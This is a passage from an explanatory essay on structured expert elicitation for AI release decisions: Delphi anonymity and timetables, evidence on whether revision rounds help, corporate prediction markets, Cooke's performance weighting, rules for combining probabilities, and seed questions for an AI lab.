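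A leader who stays off the panel can still use a written briefing to give it the facts that only they know. An executive who will later make the release decision has another reason to stay off, because their view would otherwise count in both the panel's estimates and the decision.

An executive who will make the decision can stay off the panel and still give the facilitator a sealed estimate before seeing any of the panel's. When the panel has finished, everyone can see how far the executive's estimate differs from the panel's. A head of research who knows the model well and won't make the decision is a better candidate for an anonymous place on the panel.

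### What anonymity costs

People who never have to defend an estimate may put less work into it. They also get no credit for being right, which matters most to junior staff who have good judgement but no reputation yet. A weak reason is also harder to question when nobody knows who gave it. For example, readers can't tell whether "The model fails at this all the time" comes from someone who has used the model for 200 hours or for two.

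Anonymity seems to make groups more critical. *The effects of anonymity on GDSS group process with an idea-generating task* (Jessup, Connolly and Galegher) found that people using meeting software made more comments, and more critical and probing ones, when the software hid their names. Hayne and colleagues cite a later analysis of nine experiments with 1,101 people, in which anonymity led to more critical remarks but not better decisions. In *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997) considered the evidence on anonymity's effects inconclusive.

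A lab can recover some of what it loses by keeping estimates anonymous. If the panellists agree, it can publish their names without linking anyone to an estimate. Each rationale can carry a broad label for its basis, such as "own testing" or "reports from others". The facilitator can pass questions to a panellist identified only by a code name and return the answers. Once the outcomes are known, each panellist can receive their own score in private and decide whether to share it.

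### A timetable for the two weeks before a release

Hemming and colleagues allow between two weeks and four months for preparation, and another two to six weeks for the elicitation. A lab can fit the exercise into two weeks only if it already has an outside facilitator under contract and a pool of panellists who have signed the agreements and practised the four-part question. It also has to limit the number of questions to about eight and give panellists time off from other work. This timetable starts on a Monday:

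| Day | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Two specialists from outside the panel test the wording. The lab records the rule for combining answers and the minimum group size for reporting. The executive seals an estimate. |
| 2 | The facilitator holds an opening call with one practice question. Panellists receive the leader's factual briefing and the first form. |
| 3–4 | Panellists study the questions alone and submit their first estimates and rationales. |
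| 5 | The analyst rescales the ranges and draws the graphs. The facilitator paraphrases the rationales, and their authors check them. |
| 6–7 | Weekend, in reserve for late answers. |
| 8 | Everyone receives the graphs, reasons, clarified wording and latest test results. A written discussion opens under code names. |
| 9 | The discussion continues, with a call if the panel accepts the loss of anonymity. |
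| 10 | Panellists submit their second estimates privately. |
| 11 | The analyst combines them by the recorded rule, and the panel checks the draft report. |
| 12 | The decision-makers receive the report, with the spread of estimates and the main reasons on each side. The facilitator opens the sealed estimate. |
| 13–14 | Reserve for questions and new evidence. |

The organiser should invite a few more people than the panel needs. If a panel of 16 lost members at the same rate as the panel in the reef study, only 12 would remain for the second round. Hemming and colleagues advise excluding dropouts' first-round estimates from the final average.

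If an important test result arrives on day 13, the facilitator can send it to the whole panel and reopen the questions for a day as a real-time Delphi. The report should then give the estimates from before and after the result. If the engineers have changed the model or its safeguards substantially since day 2, the old estimates apply to a different release, and the panel needs time to answer again.

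## Whether Delphi rounds make estimates more accurate

A second round takes about half of the two-week timetable. Whether it is worth the time depends on what the lab would do instead, such as averaging the first-round estimates, holding a meeting, or letting staff bet on the outcome.

### Compared with a plain average

Averaging the estimates of people who never interact takes almost no effort, so a second round is worthwhile only if it produces more accurate estimates than that average. In their review *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi was more accurate than such an average, two in which it was less accurate, and two ties.

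The 12 studies are weaker evidence than the score suggests. Rowe and Wright reviewed each one in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). Five reported statistically significant gains, though two of those may have analysed the same data. Another five found that Delphi did better more often than not, or by a margin that could be due to chance. The last two found gains only under some conditions. Parenté and colleagues' panels got better at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. Jolson and Rossow's panels of computing staff and naval personnel improved on questions in their own fields and got worse on other questions.

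Most researchers tested Delphi on students, using almanac questions such as the diameter of Jupiter. Students who don't know the answer can only move towards the guesses of others who don't know it either. The method called "Delphi" also varied between studies, and many researchers showed panellists only an average of the estimates, without the reasons behind them.

In the experiments reported in Dalkey's *The Delphi Method* (RAND, 1969), students estimated figures such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965, saw the group's median and the range of the middle half of the answers, and estimated again. After the second round, 89 of 220 group medians (about 40%) were more accurate, 51 (about 23%) were less accurate and 80 were unchanged. Dalkey thought the average improvement was not very impressive.

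Some of that improvement may come from thinking again. In two studies that Rowe and Wright cite, members of control groups revised their estimates without learning anything about each other's answers, and these groups did at least as well as the Delphi groups. If that holds for experts, a lab could get part of the benefit by asking them to answer again the next day.

Hemming and colleagues' Great Barrier Reef study asked about real future events. They found that the second round improved both individual and group estimates, and that group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates. They think the discussion helped partly by clearing up ambiguous wording. But all eight groups had the discussion, so the study can't separate its effect from the effect of reconsidering an estimate.

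Later evidence is also favourable but indirect. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a team that helped develop the IDEA protocol, cites work in which groups using it accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. This is closer to a lab's problem than almanac questions are, because nobody knew the answers at the time. But the accuracy of the final predictions doesn't show how much the second round contributed.

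### Compared with a meeting

In Rowe and Wright's 1999 review, Delphi outperformed ordinary meetings in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, excluded two papers that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates, which reduced the number of studies favoring Delphi to three, with one still favoring meetings.

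In a further study, Brockhoff found Delphi more accurate than meetings on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts. That would count against using Delphi in a lab, which mostly needs forecasts. However, Dalkey describes an experiment by Campbell in which students forecast 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate on 13, and groups that could work however they liked were more accurate on two.

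Campbell then had all the groups meet and agree on answers for some of the indices. The meetings made the Delphi groups' forecasts worse in seven of nine cases but improved the other groups' forecasts in six of nine. The number of cases is very small, but the results are a reason not to follow a Delphi exercise with a meeting to finalise the estimate.

Graefe and Armstrong compared four methods more systematically, using 227 students in 44 groups, 11 for each method. Each group estimated ten percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 2000. Members of the "nominal groups" made private estimates before and after a discussion, much as in IDEA. In the prediction markets, students traded contracts whose final value depended on the right answer, and the last price served as the group's estimate.

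| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse than meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of meetings, but the overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was the only method that was significantly more accurate than a plain average of the members' first estimates across all ten questions, and the gain was modest.

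The students had no boss in the room, and Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy, so Delphi's advantage could be larger in a lab. Rowe and Wright raise the possibility that it could be smaller, because colleagues who know one another's strengths can decide whose opinion to trust. Strangers in an experiment can't do this, and anonymity prevents it. Burgman and colleagues' workshops suggest that people are not very good at judging whom to trust, but no experiment has compared Delphi with meetings inside an AI lab.

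It is also unclear whether IDEA's discussion makes estimates more accurate than written feedback does. Rowe and Wright list six earlier comparisons between Delphi and nominal groups. Two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

### Who changes their mind

Delphi can make a panel's average estimate more accurate even if panellists learn nothing except what the others think. This happens if the people who know less revise their estimates more, because the average then moves towards the estimates of those who know more.

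Suppose five panellists estimate how many of 40 tasks a model will complete, and the true number will be 20. Their first estimates are 18, 22, 30, 34 and 36, and the two lowest come from people who have tested the model. The facilitator reports the median, which is 30. The two who tested the model keep their estimates, as does the panellist who said 30. The other two move halfway towards the median, to 32 and 33. The average falls from 28 to 27, slightly closer to the true number.

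But the median is still 30. Dalkey pointed out that the median can't change unless somebody crosses it, so a lab that reports medians gains nothing when panellists only move closer to the middle. It gains if the panellist at 30 learns why a colleague said 18 and drops to 24, because the median then becomes 24.

There is some evidence that participants whose first answers are more accurate are less likely to change them. Dalkey found this pattern in his experiments, as did Rowe and Wright in a 1996 experiment and Becker and colleagues in their online networks.

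But people also keep their estimates because they are already near the median and see no reason to move. Dalkey concluded from his data that the "pull of the median" was much stronger than the pull of the true answer. Still, among people equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, so knowledge seems to have played some part.

People might also stick to their estimates because they are confident, whether or not they know more. Scheibe and colleagues found that confident panellists changed their answers less, but Rowe and Wright found no such relationship. If confidence does matter, a confident head of research can pull the group's average toward their own estimate even when all estimates are anonymous.

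In the earlier panel, the head of research says 35% and five colleagues average 58%, so the group's average is about 54.2%. If the facilitator reports that average and the colleagues each move halfway towards it, while the head of research stays put, the new average is about 52.6%. That is a small change, but if the rounds continue this way until the panel agrees, everyone ends up at 35%. Stopping after two rounds and reporting the median instead of the average largely prevents this.

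### Numbers or reasons

In their 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared second rounds in which panellists received no feedback, the group's averages, or other people's reasons without the averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. The other two groups made larger changes that did not tend to improve accuracy.

Panellists who see only that others' numbers differ from their own feel pressure to conform but can't tell who is right. Sharing reasons gives them something to check. The lack of reasons may also explain why markets did poorly in Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, since traders could see the price move but not why someone was buying.

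Dalkey found no benefit from sharing reasons. He asked students whose answers fell outside the middle half of the group to give reasons, and passed these on along with the median. The students' answers became no more accurate than those of a control group. However, the students had already revised their answers once after seeing the numbers, and they may have had few good reasons to offer on questions such as how many telephones there are in Africa.

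Panellists in an AI lab often know things their colleagues don't, such as how a model got past a particular safeguard, so seeing each other's reasons should help them more than it would help students. Rowe and Wright recommend sending everyone the average or median estimate together with reasons from all panellists, because people who give the same estimate may have different reasons for it.

A lab could also try sending panellists the reasons a day before the numbers. They could then revise their estimates in response to the evidence before seeing the group's median, so those first revisions couldn't be copying it. No study cited here has tested that order, but it would take little extra effort.

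### Sackman's critique and the problem with agreement

Sackman's *Delphi Critique* (1975) compared conventional Delphi practice with professional standards for experiments and opinion questionnaires, including those of the American Psychological Association. He concluded that it did not satisfactorily meet many of those standards. Other critics in the same period complained of ambiguous questions and superficial analysis.

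Defenders of Delphi mostly blamed the way people used it. Linstone and Turoff argued that Delphi attracts people without the skills to run it because it looks simple. Rowe and Wright accept that many early studies were poor. They add that later studies were better designed but tested simplified versions of Delphi, which they consider a poor guide to how well the full method works.

If the experiments didn't test real Delphi, as this defence claims, then neither their failures nor their 12 successes are evidence about whether it works. Blaming every bad result on bad execution also makes the method impossible to refute. The defence is more convincing when it specifies in advance what good execution requires, such as experts who know the field and feedback that includes reasons, because researchers can then test it.

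Organisers are especially likely to make the mistake of treating agreement as a sign of success. Estimates can converge without becoming more accurate, as they did in Lorenz and colleagues' study of students in Zurich.

Dalkey could compare agreement with accuracy because he knew the right answers. In the first round, a wider spread of answers went with a larger average error, so a wide spread was a useful warning of error. After feedback, the spread shrank by more than the error did, so for the same spread, second-round answers were typically further from the truth than first-round answers.

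Suppose six panellists first estimate a risk at between 1% and 20%, with a median of 4%. After seeing the median, they all answer between 3% and 6%. If nobody learned a new fact, the panel knows no more than it did before, but a report that gives only the second range will make the risk look well understood. If the true risk is 15%, the second round has removed the wide spread of answers that was the only sign the median might be wrong.

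Students in Graefe and Armstrong's Delphi groups perceived more disagreement than those using any other method, yet they were the most confident in their group's answers. Seeing disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily make people distrust the result. A lab can publish the spread of estimates from both rounds and ask everyone who revises their estimate to explain why in writing. If most say they did so because others disagreed, readers should rely on the first-round spread.

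### Betting markets at Google, Ford and a third firm

Companies have also collected staff opinions through prediction markets, in which employees buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one unit, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a probability of roughly 70%. A market needs no facilitator, and traders can revise their estimates until the question closes. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and a large producer of basic materials that the published paper doesn't name.

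Only Ford had official forecasts to compare with the market's. Its experts predict weekly sales of each model, and most traders had no access to those predictions. According to Cowgill and Zitzewitz's 2013 draft of *Corporate Prediction Markets*, the market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the experts', so its typical error was about 13% smaller. If the two were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

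At the other two firms, the market was more accurate than the rougher forecasts experts had made while setting up the contracts. At Google, for example, a product manager might divide the possible number of Gmail users into five ranges that seemed equally likely. These experts may have put less effort into their forecasts than Ford's forecasters did.

Google's prediction markets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project and their friends made about 10% of the trades and leaned towards the optimistic side, as did new employees. On days when Google's stock rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes for the company traded three to four percentage points higher than usual.

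In an earlier paper on the same markets, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (2008), Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that people who sat within a few feet of one another made similar trades. This is another reason to draw panellists from different teams.

The biases at Google faded over time as experienced traders bet against them and profited, while people who lost tended to stop trading. A Delphi panel has no such correction. If the engineers building a safeguard are too optimistic about it, their estimates count as much as anyone's unless the lab weights panellists by their past accuracy. Google and the third firm also publicised their most successful traders, which gave employees an incentive to be accurate that anonymous panellists lack.

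The markets could also alert senior managers to bad news. A senior Google executive told a company meeting that staff had bet heavily against an important hiring goal, which the company had missed for six quarters in a row. Management looked into the problem, changed its plans and met the goal that quarter. This suggests that employees will bet against their leaders' stated goals and that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

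Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* says that company prediction markets more widely have a mixed record. There is also no good evidence that markets beat Delphi. Graefe's thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, reports a field experiment on long-term forecasts in which the two did equally well. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites early studies in which IDEA performed well compared with markets.

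Prediction markets would work poorly for some of an AI lab's hardest questions. Google had to leave some projects out of its markets because too few people could know about them, and a lab would face the same limit with security weaknesses. A bet that a catastrophe will happen would also pay out only afterward, when the winners might have little use for the money. If the payout were large, employees who made that bet would have a financial interest in the catastrophe happening.

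### From short-run questions to rare catastrophes

Researchers differ on whether results from almanac questions carry over even to ordinary forecasts. Based on other experiments, Dalkey thought people answer almanac questions much as they make short-range predictions. Graefe and Armstrong are more cautious, and cite evidence that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions don't carry over to forecasts.

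The size of the errors is one reason to doubt that the results apply to catastrophes. Graefe and Armstrong's Delphi groups missed by 5.6 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to be useful for estimating the share of Americans over 65, but a panel with the same error couldn't tell a risk of 0.1% from one of 5%.

The explanation for why revision helps is also less plausible for catastrophes. It assumes that panellists who know more hold firm, but people usually learn how much they know by finding out when they were wrong. Nobody has had that feedback on AI-enabled billion-dollar cyberattacks, so panellists may hold firm because of their temperament or their public positions. Parenté and colleagues' panels improved their forecasts of when events would happen but not of whether they would. This is a further reason for caution, because a lab's most serious questions are about whether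 an event will happen.

Panellists may also have little to teach one another. In one of the tied studies in the 1999 review, every member had the same information, and Rowe and Wright note that this left Delphi nothing to improve. When panellists all read the same evaluation report, a second round can correct misreadings of it but not errors in the report.

The second round should still help with mistakes that panellists can recognise once someone points them out, without waiting for a catastrophe to reveal them. For example, a biosecurity specialist can learn that a safeguard doesn't cover a certain kind of request, or an engineer can learn that a laboratory step is harder than it sounds.

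A lab can test part of this itself by including questions that will soon have answers and scoring the medians from both rounds, though this would take a long time. Ten exercises with eight such questions each would give 80 pairs of medians. At the rates Dalkey found, about 32 medians would improve between rounds and 19 would get worse, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly one time in ten.

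Even clear evidence that Delphi rounds improve accuracy would apply most directly to questions like those tested. In the cyberattack chain, a lab could reasonably trust a revised estimate of how often testers get past the safeguards, because it can compare earlier estimates of that kind with results. It has no comparable results for the chance that an attack causes a billion dollars in damage, so it can judge a revised estimate only by the reasons panellists give for the change.

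## Weighting experts by their record and combining the estimates

By day 11 of the two-week timetable, the analyst has perhaps a dozen second estimates and has to combine them into one figure. Counting everyone equally is simplest, but it ignores useful information if one panellist's ranges have usually contained the truth and another's have usually missed it. Cooke's classical model measures that difference with seed questions and converts it into weights.

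### How the classical model scores an expert

For each quantity, an expert gives a 5% quantile, a median and a 95% quantile. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first, a 50% chance of being below the second and a 95% chance of being below the third. For example, an expert asked how many of 40 tasks a model will complete might answer 10, 22 and 34.

These values divide the possible answers into four ranges with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten seed questions, the true answers should fall in the four ranges about 0.5, 4.5, 4.5 and 0.5 times. The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit. Here it is for a junior evaluator and a confident senior colleague:

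| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Junior evaluator | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Senior colleague | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 27.3 | 0.000005 |

The statistic is 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*), where *N* is the number of seed questions, *p* is the probability of a range and *s* is the share of true answers that fell in it. For the evaluator, that is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45)), or about 0.89.

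If an expert's probabilities were right and the questions were independent, the statistic would roughly follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance under those assumptions of a statistic at least as large as the expert's. That chance is 83% for the evaluator and about one in 200,000 for the senior colleague, whose 90% ranges missed the truth eight times out of ten.

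An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true answer, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst measures the interval on a logarithmic scale if the quantity varies over several orders of magnitude. The information score is Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *q* is the share of the interval covered by each of the expert's four ranges. If the interval runs from 0 to 40, an expert who answers 10, 22 and 34 scores about 0.23, and one who answers 22, 24 and 26 scores about 1.76. The analyst averages these scores over the questions.

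An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. If the average information scores are 0.23 for the evaluator and 1.76 for the senior colleague, the products are about 0.19 and 0.000009. The evaluator gets about 20,000 times as much weight, even though the senior colleague's answers are nearly eight times as informative. Calibration usually dominates the weights because calibration scores often vary by a factor of 10,000 within a small panel.

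Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that maximises the combined answer's calibration times its information on the seed questions. Cooke included a cut-off because it let him prove that, over many questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' whole distributions. For the probability of a single event, this is the weighted mean of their probabilities.

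### What the scores do to rank

Job titles don't affect the weights. The classical model gives the senior colleague almost no influence, whereas anonymity with equal weights would have given that person as much as everyone else. Because status is a weak predictor of accuracy, a lab should expect some senior experts to get less weight than their junior colleagues.

But the model can also give a leader more influence than a meeting would. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) reviewed 45 panels, and in 15 of them a single expert received all the weight. If that expert is the head of research, the lab will adopt the head of research's estimate unchanged, even after collecting a dozen estimates privately.

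In one of the 45 panels, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts at a property investment firm estimated office rents. One portfolio manager received all the weight. One risk analyst gave the most informative answers on the panel but had a calibration score of 0.00006. The weights may well have been right, since the seed questions were also about rents, in Dutch cities. Still, a lab should think hard before accepting a result that gives no weight to the people it employs to assess risk.

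Leaders will also have an advantage if the seed questions are about evaluation results they see early, because the scores will then partly measure access to information.

Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to tell clients that an expert with zero weight still has value, because the other experts have already contributed that person's knowledge. But an overconfident engineer may be the only panellist who has tested a particular safeguard. The engineer's rationale should therefore go to everyone in the second round, whatever weight the engineer's estimate later gets.

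Some practitioners set the cut-off low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice. A low cut-off would make one person less likely to dominate a lab's estimate, though it would hardly help the senior colleague in the example.

### Testing the weights on fresh questions

In 27 of the 45 panels, performance weights scored better than both equal weights and the best single expert. Equal weights came first in only one. But Cooke and Goossens scored the weights on the same seed questions they had used to set them, so the comparison favored performance weights, which had been chosen to do well on those questions.

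In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) tested whether performance weights kept their advantage on questions that had not been used to set them. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least nine about one time in five.

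Cooke and his colleagues object that this test is biased against performance weights. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the bias with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert gave heads a probability of 80% and the other gave it 20%, so they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails and tries to predict it from the other nine tosses, the first expert looks four times as good as the second, and the combined probability of tails falls to 32%. Removing a head lowers the combined probability of heads to 32% in the same way, so the performance weights always make the removed outcome seem less likely than equal weights would.

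Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, used a different test. He took 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions, split each set of questions in half, and used the weights from each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Cooke put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.0012, but that is the probability of 21 or more wins. The probability of 20 or more is about 0.005, assuming that two comparisons using the same experts are independent.

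The property study was one of the 13. The questions in its second half appear to be about the rents the firm wanted to know, those of its own buildings, which became available a year later. On these questions, weights from the first half gave a calibration score of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for equal weights, and the answers were four times as informative. This is one of the few cases where anyone could check performance weights against the quantities the panel was set up to estimate.

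Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tried every possible way of splitting the seed questions. Colson and Cooke corrected some errors in the 2014 code and applied it to 33 newer studies. They focused on splits that used 80% of the questions to set the weights, because weights based on fewer questions were unstable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this analysis to 49 studies.

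| Test | Wins for performance weights | Chance of doing this well if the methods were equal |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen: remove one question at a time | 9 of 14 | 21% |
| Cooke: split the questions in half | 20 of 26 | 0.5% |
| Eggstaff and colleagues: every split | 45 of 62 | 0.02% |
| Colson and Cooke: 80% of questions set the weights | 26 of 33 | 0.1% |
| Cooke and colleagues: 80% of questions set the weights | 42 of 49 | Below 0.001% |

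These tests overlap, since the 49 studies include the 33 and several tests reuse the older panels. Two analyses by Lin and Cheng were more mixed, with a significant advantage for performance weights in a sample of 28 studies but none when they expanded the sample to 40. Colson and Cooke question these results because some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of the standard software.

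Much of the favourable evidence comes from the model's inventor and his co-authors, but they have published the data, so others can rerun the comparisons. On balance, the evidence supports their view that performance weights usually get a better combined score on new questions from the same field.

### Narrower ranges, slightly worse calibration

A higher combined score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate estimate, because the score is calibration multiplied by information. In the 49 studies, performance weights had an average calibration score of 0.43 on fresh questions, while equal weights had 0.54. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Performance weights had the higher combined score because their ranges were narrower. In Colson and Cooke's analysis, performance weights were about twice as informative as equal weights, which according to Cooke and colleagues corresponds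 roughly to ranges half as wide.

A range half as wide is worth a small loss of calibration if the lab is deciding how many engineers to assign to a safeguard. A lab that wants to know how bad things could plausibly get may prefer the wider range.

Performance weighting also had a larger advantage in studies where one expert received all the weight. Its combined score on fresh questions was typically 2.0 times that of equal weights in those studies, compared with 1.4 times in the others. A lab that adopts performance weighting for accuracy should therefore be prepared for the combined estimate to be one person's judgement.

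The evidence on best guesses is less consistent. Cooke reported in 2008 that an earlier study had found no significant difference between the two methods in how close their medians came to the truth. Eggstaff and colleagues later found that the performance-weighted median was closer in 74% of 75 million predictions. Those predictions came from repeatedly splitting the same 62 studies, so the evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

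Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing a best guess. Averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median. So performance weighting reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weighting, even on the questions used to set the weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from asking everyone for a range and combining the distributions.

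In an example from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the true number was 200. When the experts' distributions were combined instead, the median was close to the true number with both equal weights and performance weights.

Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can hide disagreement. If one expert gives a range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the low ends and the high ends produces a range of 5 to 6. Neither expert considers that range likely, and it makes two people who disagree completely look sure of the same thing. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke discuss, ranges averaged this way failed a standard calibration test at the 5% level.

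### Luck, bad days and lasting skill

Ten questions are a small sample for deciding how much influence a person gets. If one of the evaluator's answers had fallen just below the 5% value instead of just above it, the counts would have been 2, 3, 4 and 1, and the calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Seven experts each had all the weight on some sets and none on others.

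Economists have met a similar problem when combining forecasts. A simple average often beats a weighted one, because errors in estimating the weights cancel the gain from weighting.

If experts differed only by luck, shuffling answers between them would not systematically change their scores. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial*, tested this on 44 panels. For each panel, they created a set of imaginary experts 1,000 times, taking each imaginary expert's answer to each question from a randomly chosen panellist. If only luck were involved, the real panel's average calibration score should beat that of most shuffled panels about half the time. It did in 37 of the 44 panels, which would happen by chance about three times in a million. The worst real experts also scored lower than the worst imaginary ones, as one would expect if some people consistently did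 poorly.

The results were weaker in the 17 studies that asked for five values per question instead of three. When Marti and colleagues used all five values, the average score was still significantly higher than chance would predict, but the best expert's score and the spread of scores were not. In later work on 49 panels, the same three researchers estimated that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of studies.

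Shuffling can show that some people did consistently better across the questions in one exercise, but not that they would do better next month. A tired or distracted expert might give overconfident answers to all ten questions, and shuffling would break up that pattern just as it would break up one caused by a real lack of skill. A lab can check whether the differences last by giving the same panellists new seed questions at the next release, which would also provide more answers for setting the weights.

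### Equal weights and tournament weights

Cooke and Goossens see no scientific objection to equal weights if the combined answer is acceptably calibrated. The equal-weight answer usually was in their 45 panels, but in seven its calibration score was 0.05 or lower. Equal weights are also quicker, since a full study with seed questions takes one to three months of someone's work. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the seed-question method "fairly demanding".

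Forecasting tournaments also weight people by their record, but they score each forecast separately. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that happens scores 0.01, and someone who gives it 40% scores 0.36. The Good Judgment Project, which won a five-year tournament run by the US intelligence agencies' research arm, picked its superforecasters from more than 3,000 participants. Colson and Cooke point out that relying on this group amounts to giving zero weight to 98% of participants.

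Cooke objects to scoring forecasts one at a time. Two forecasters might each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, with their forecasts spread evenly from 5% to 95%. It rains on 5% of the days the first forecaster puts at 5%, 15% of the days put at 15%, and so on. It never rains on the days the second forecaster puts below 50%, and it always rains on the rest. The second forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.08 against 0.17, despite being badly calibrated when the first is perfectly calibrated.

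Cooke considers this a fault in the Brier score, but for many purposes the second forecaster is more useful. If "rain" meant that a model could carry out a dangerous task, that forecaster would have separated the dangerous models from the safe ones without a mistake, and the lab could correct the underconfident probabilities once it noticed the pattern. The classical model is better for judging whether someone's ranges are well calibrated, and the Brier score is better for finding people who can tell cases apart.

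Tournament scoring needs a lot of questions with yes-or-no answers. Superforecasters earn their status over many forecasts, whereas a lab's panellists may have answered only ten seed questions. A lab could instead invite people with tournament records, including on AI questions, but it would then be assuming that skill at public questions carries over to confidential ones.

### How the combining rule can decide the outcome

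Suppose five panellists put the probability of a serious harm at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, and the lab has decided to add safeguards if the panel's estimate exceeds 10%.

| Rule | Combined estimate | Above 10%? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | Yes |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 5.7% | No |
| Median | 5% | No |
| Average of the log odds | 6.6% | No |
| All weight on the panellist at 1% | 1% | No |
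| All weight on the panellist at 60% | 60% | Yes |

To average the log odds, the analyst converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), takes the mean, and converts the result back. Here the mean is −2.64, which corresponds to 6.6%.

If one of the five panellists is right and the lab has no idea which, the chance of harm is the mean of their estimates, 15.6%. That is a good argument for the mean, but a single panellist can push it over the limit. The other four estimates add up to 18%, so the fifth panellist only has to answer more than 32%.

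Averaging log odds lets one very confident optimist pull the combined estimate down sharply. If the panellist at 1% says one in a million instead, the combined estimate falls from 6.6% to 1.1%, while the mean barely changes. An answer of exactly zero would make the combined estimate zero, whatever everyone else thought. This is a serious drawback for estimates of rare catastrophes, because people have little basis for distinguishing one in a thousand from one in a million.

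The median largely protects the result from both kinds of extreme answer, but it would be 5% whether the most worried panellist had said 6% or 99%. If that panellist is the only one who has seen the safeguards fail, the lab discards its best evidence by using the median.

Researchers on the Good Judgment Project often moved the combined forecast further from 50%. They reasoned that each forecaster has only part of the evidence, so people who independently lean the same way should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5, for example, would turn 6.6% into 1.9%. A lab has little reason to make this adjustment if its panellists have all read the same reports. When the probabilities are small, the adjustment also always lowers the estimated risk.

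None of these rules is right for every question. The lab should choose one when it sets the limit, since a 10% limit on the mean is much stricter for this panel than a 10% limit on the median. If an executive could choose the rule after seeing the estimates, they could pick the one that gave the result they wanted. The report should also list the five estimates without names, because a single figure would not show that one panellist thinks the harm is more likely than not.

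### Seed questions for an AI lab

A seed question has to come from the experts' own field, and the experts mustn't know the answer yet. General-knowledge questions won't do, because earlier work by Cooke and others found that people's performance on them doesn't predict how well they judge quantities in their field. Forthcoming test results are the obvious source for a lab. The cyberattack chain suggests some others:

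| Step in the chain | Possible seed question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group tries to use the model | How many accounts will the lab ban for attempted hacking next month? | Depends on how hard investigators look |
| It gets past the safeguards | How many hours will outside testers need to get past them? | Testers may give up sooner than criminals |
| The model makes the attack possible | How many of 40 new hacking tasks will the model complete? | Test systems may be easier than real ones |
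| The damage reaches a billion dollars | What will insurers pay out for cyberattacks next quarter? | Few quarters include a very large attack |

Seed questions can fail even when they seem relevant. Cooke and Goossens describe a panel on space debris whose seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in particular years. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and assumed steady growth, but the numbers were almost random. A lab would have the same problem if it asked for scores on a benchmark that none of its panellists followed.

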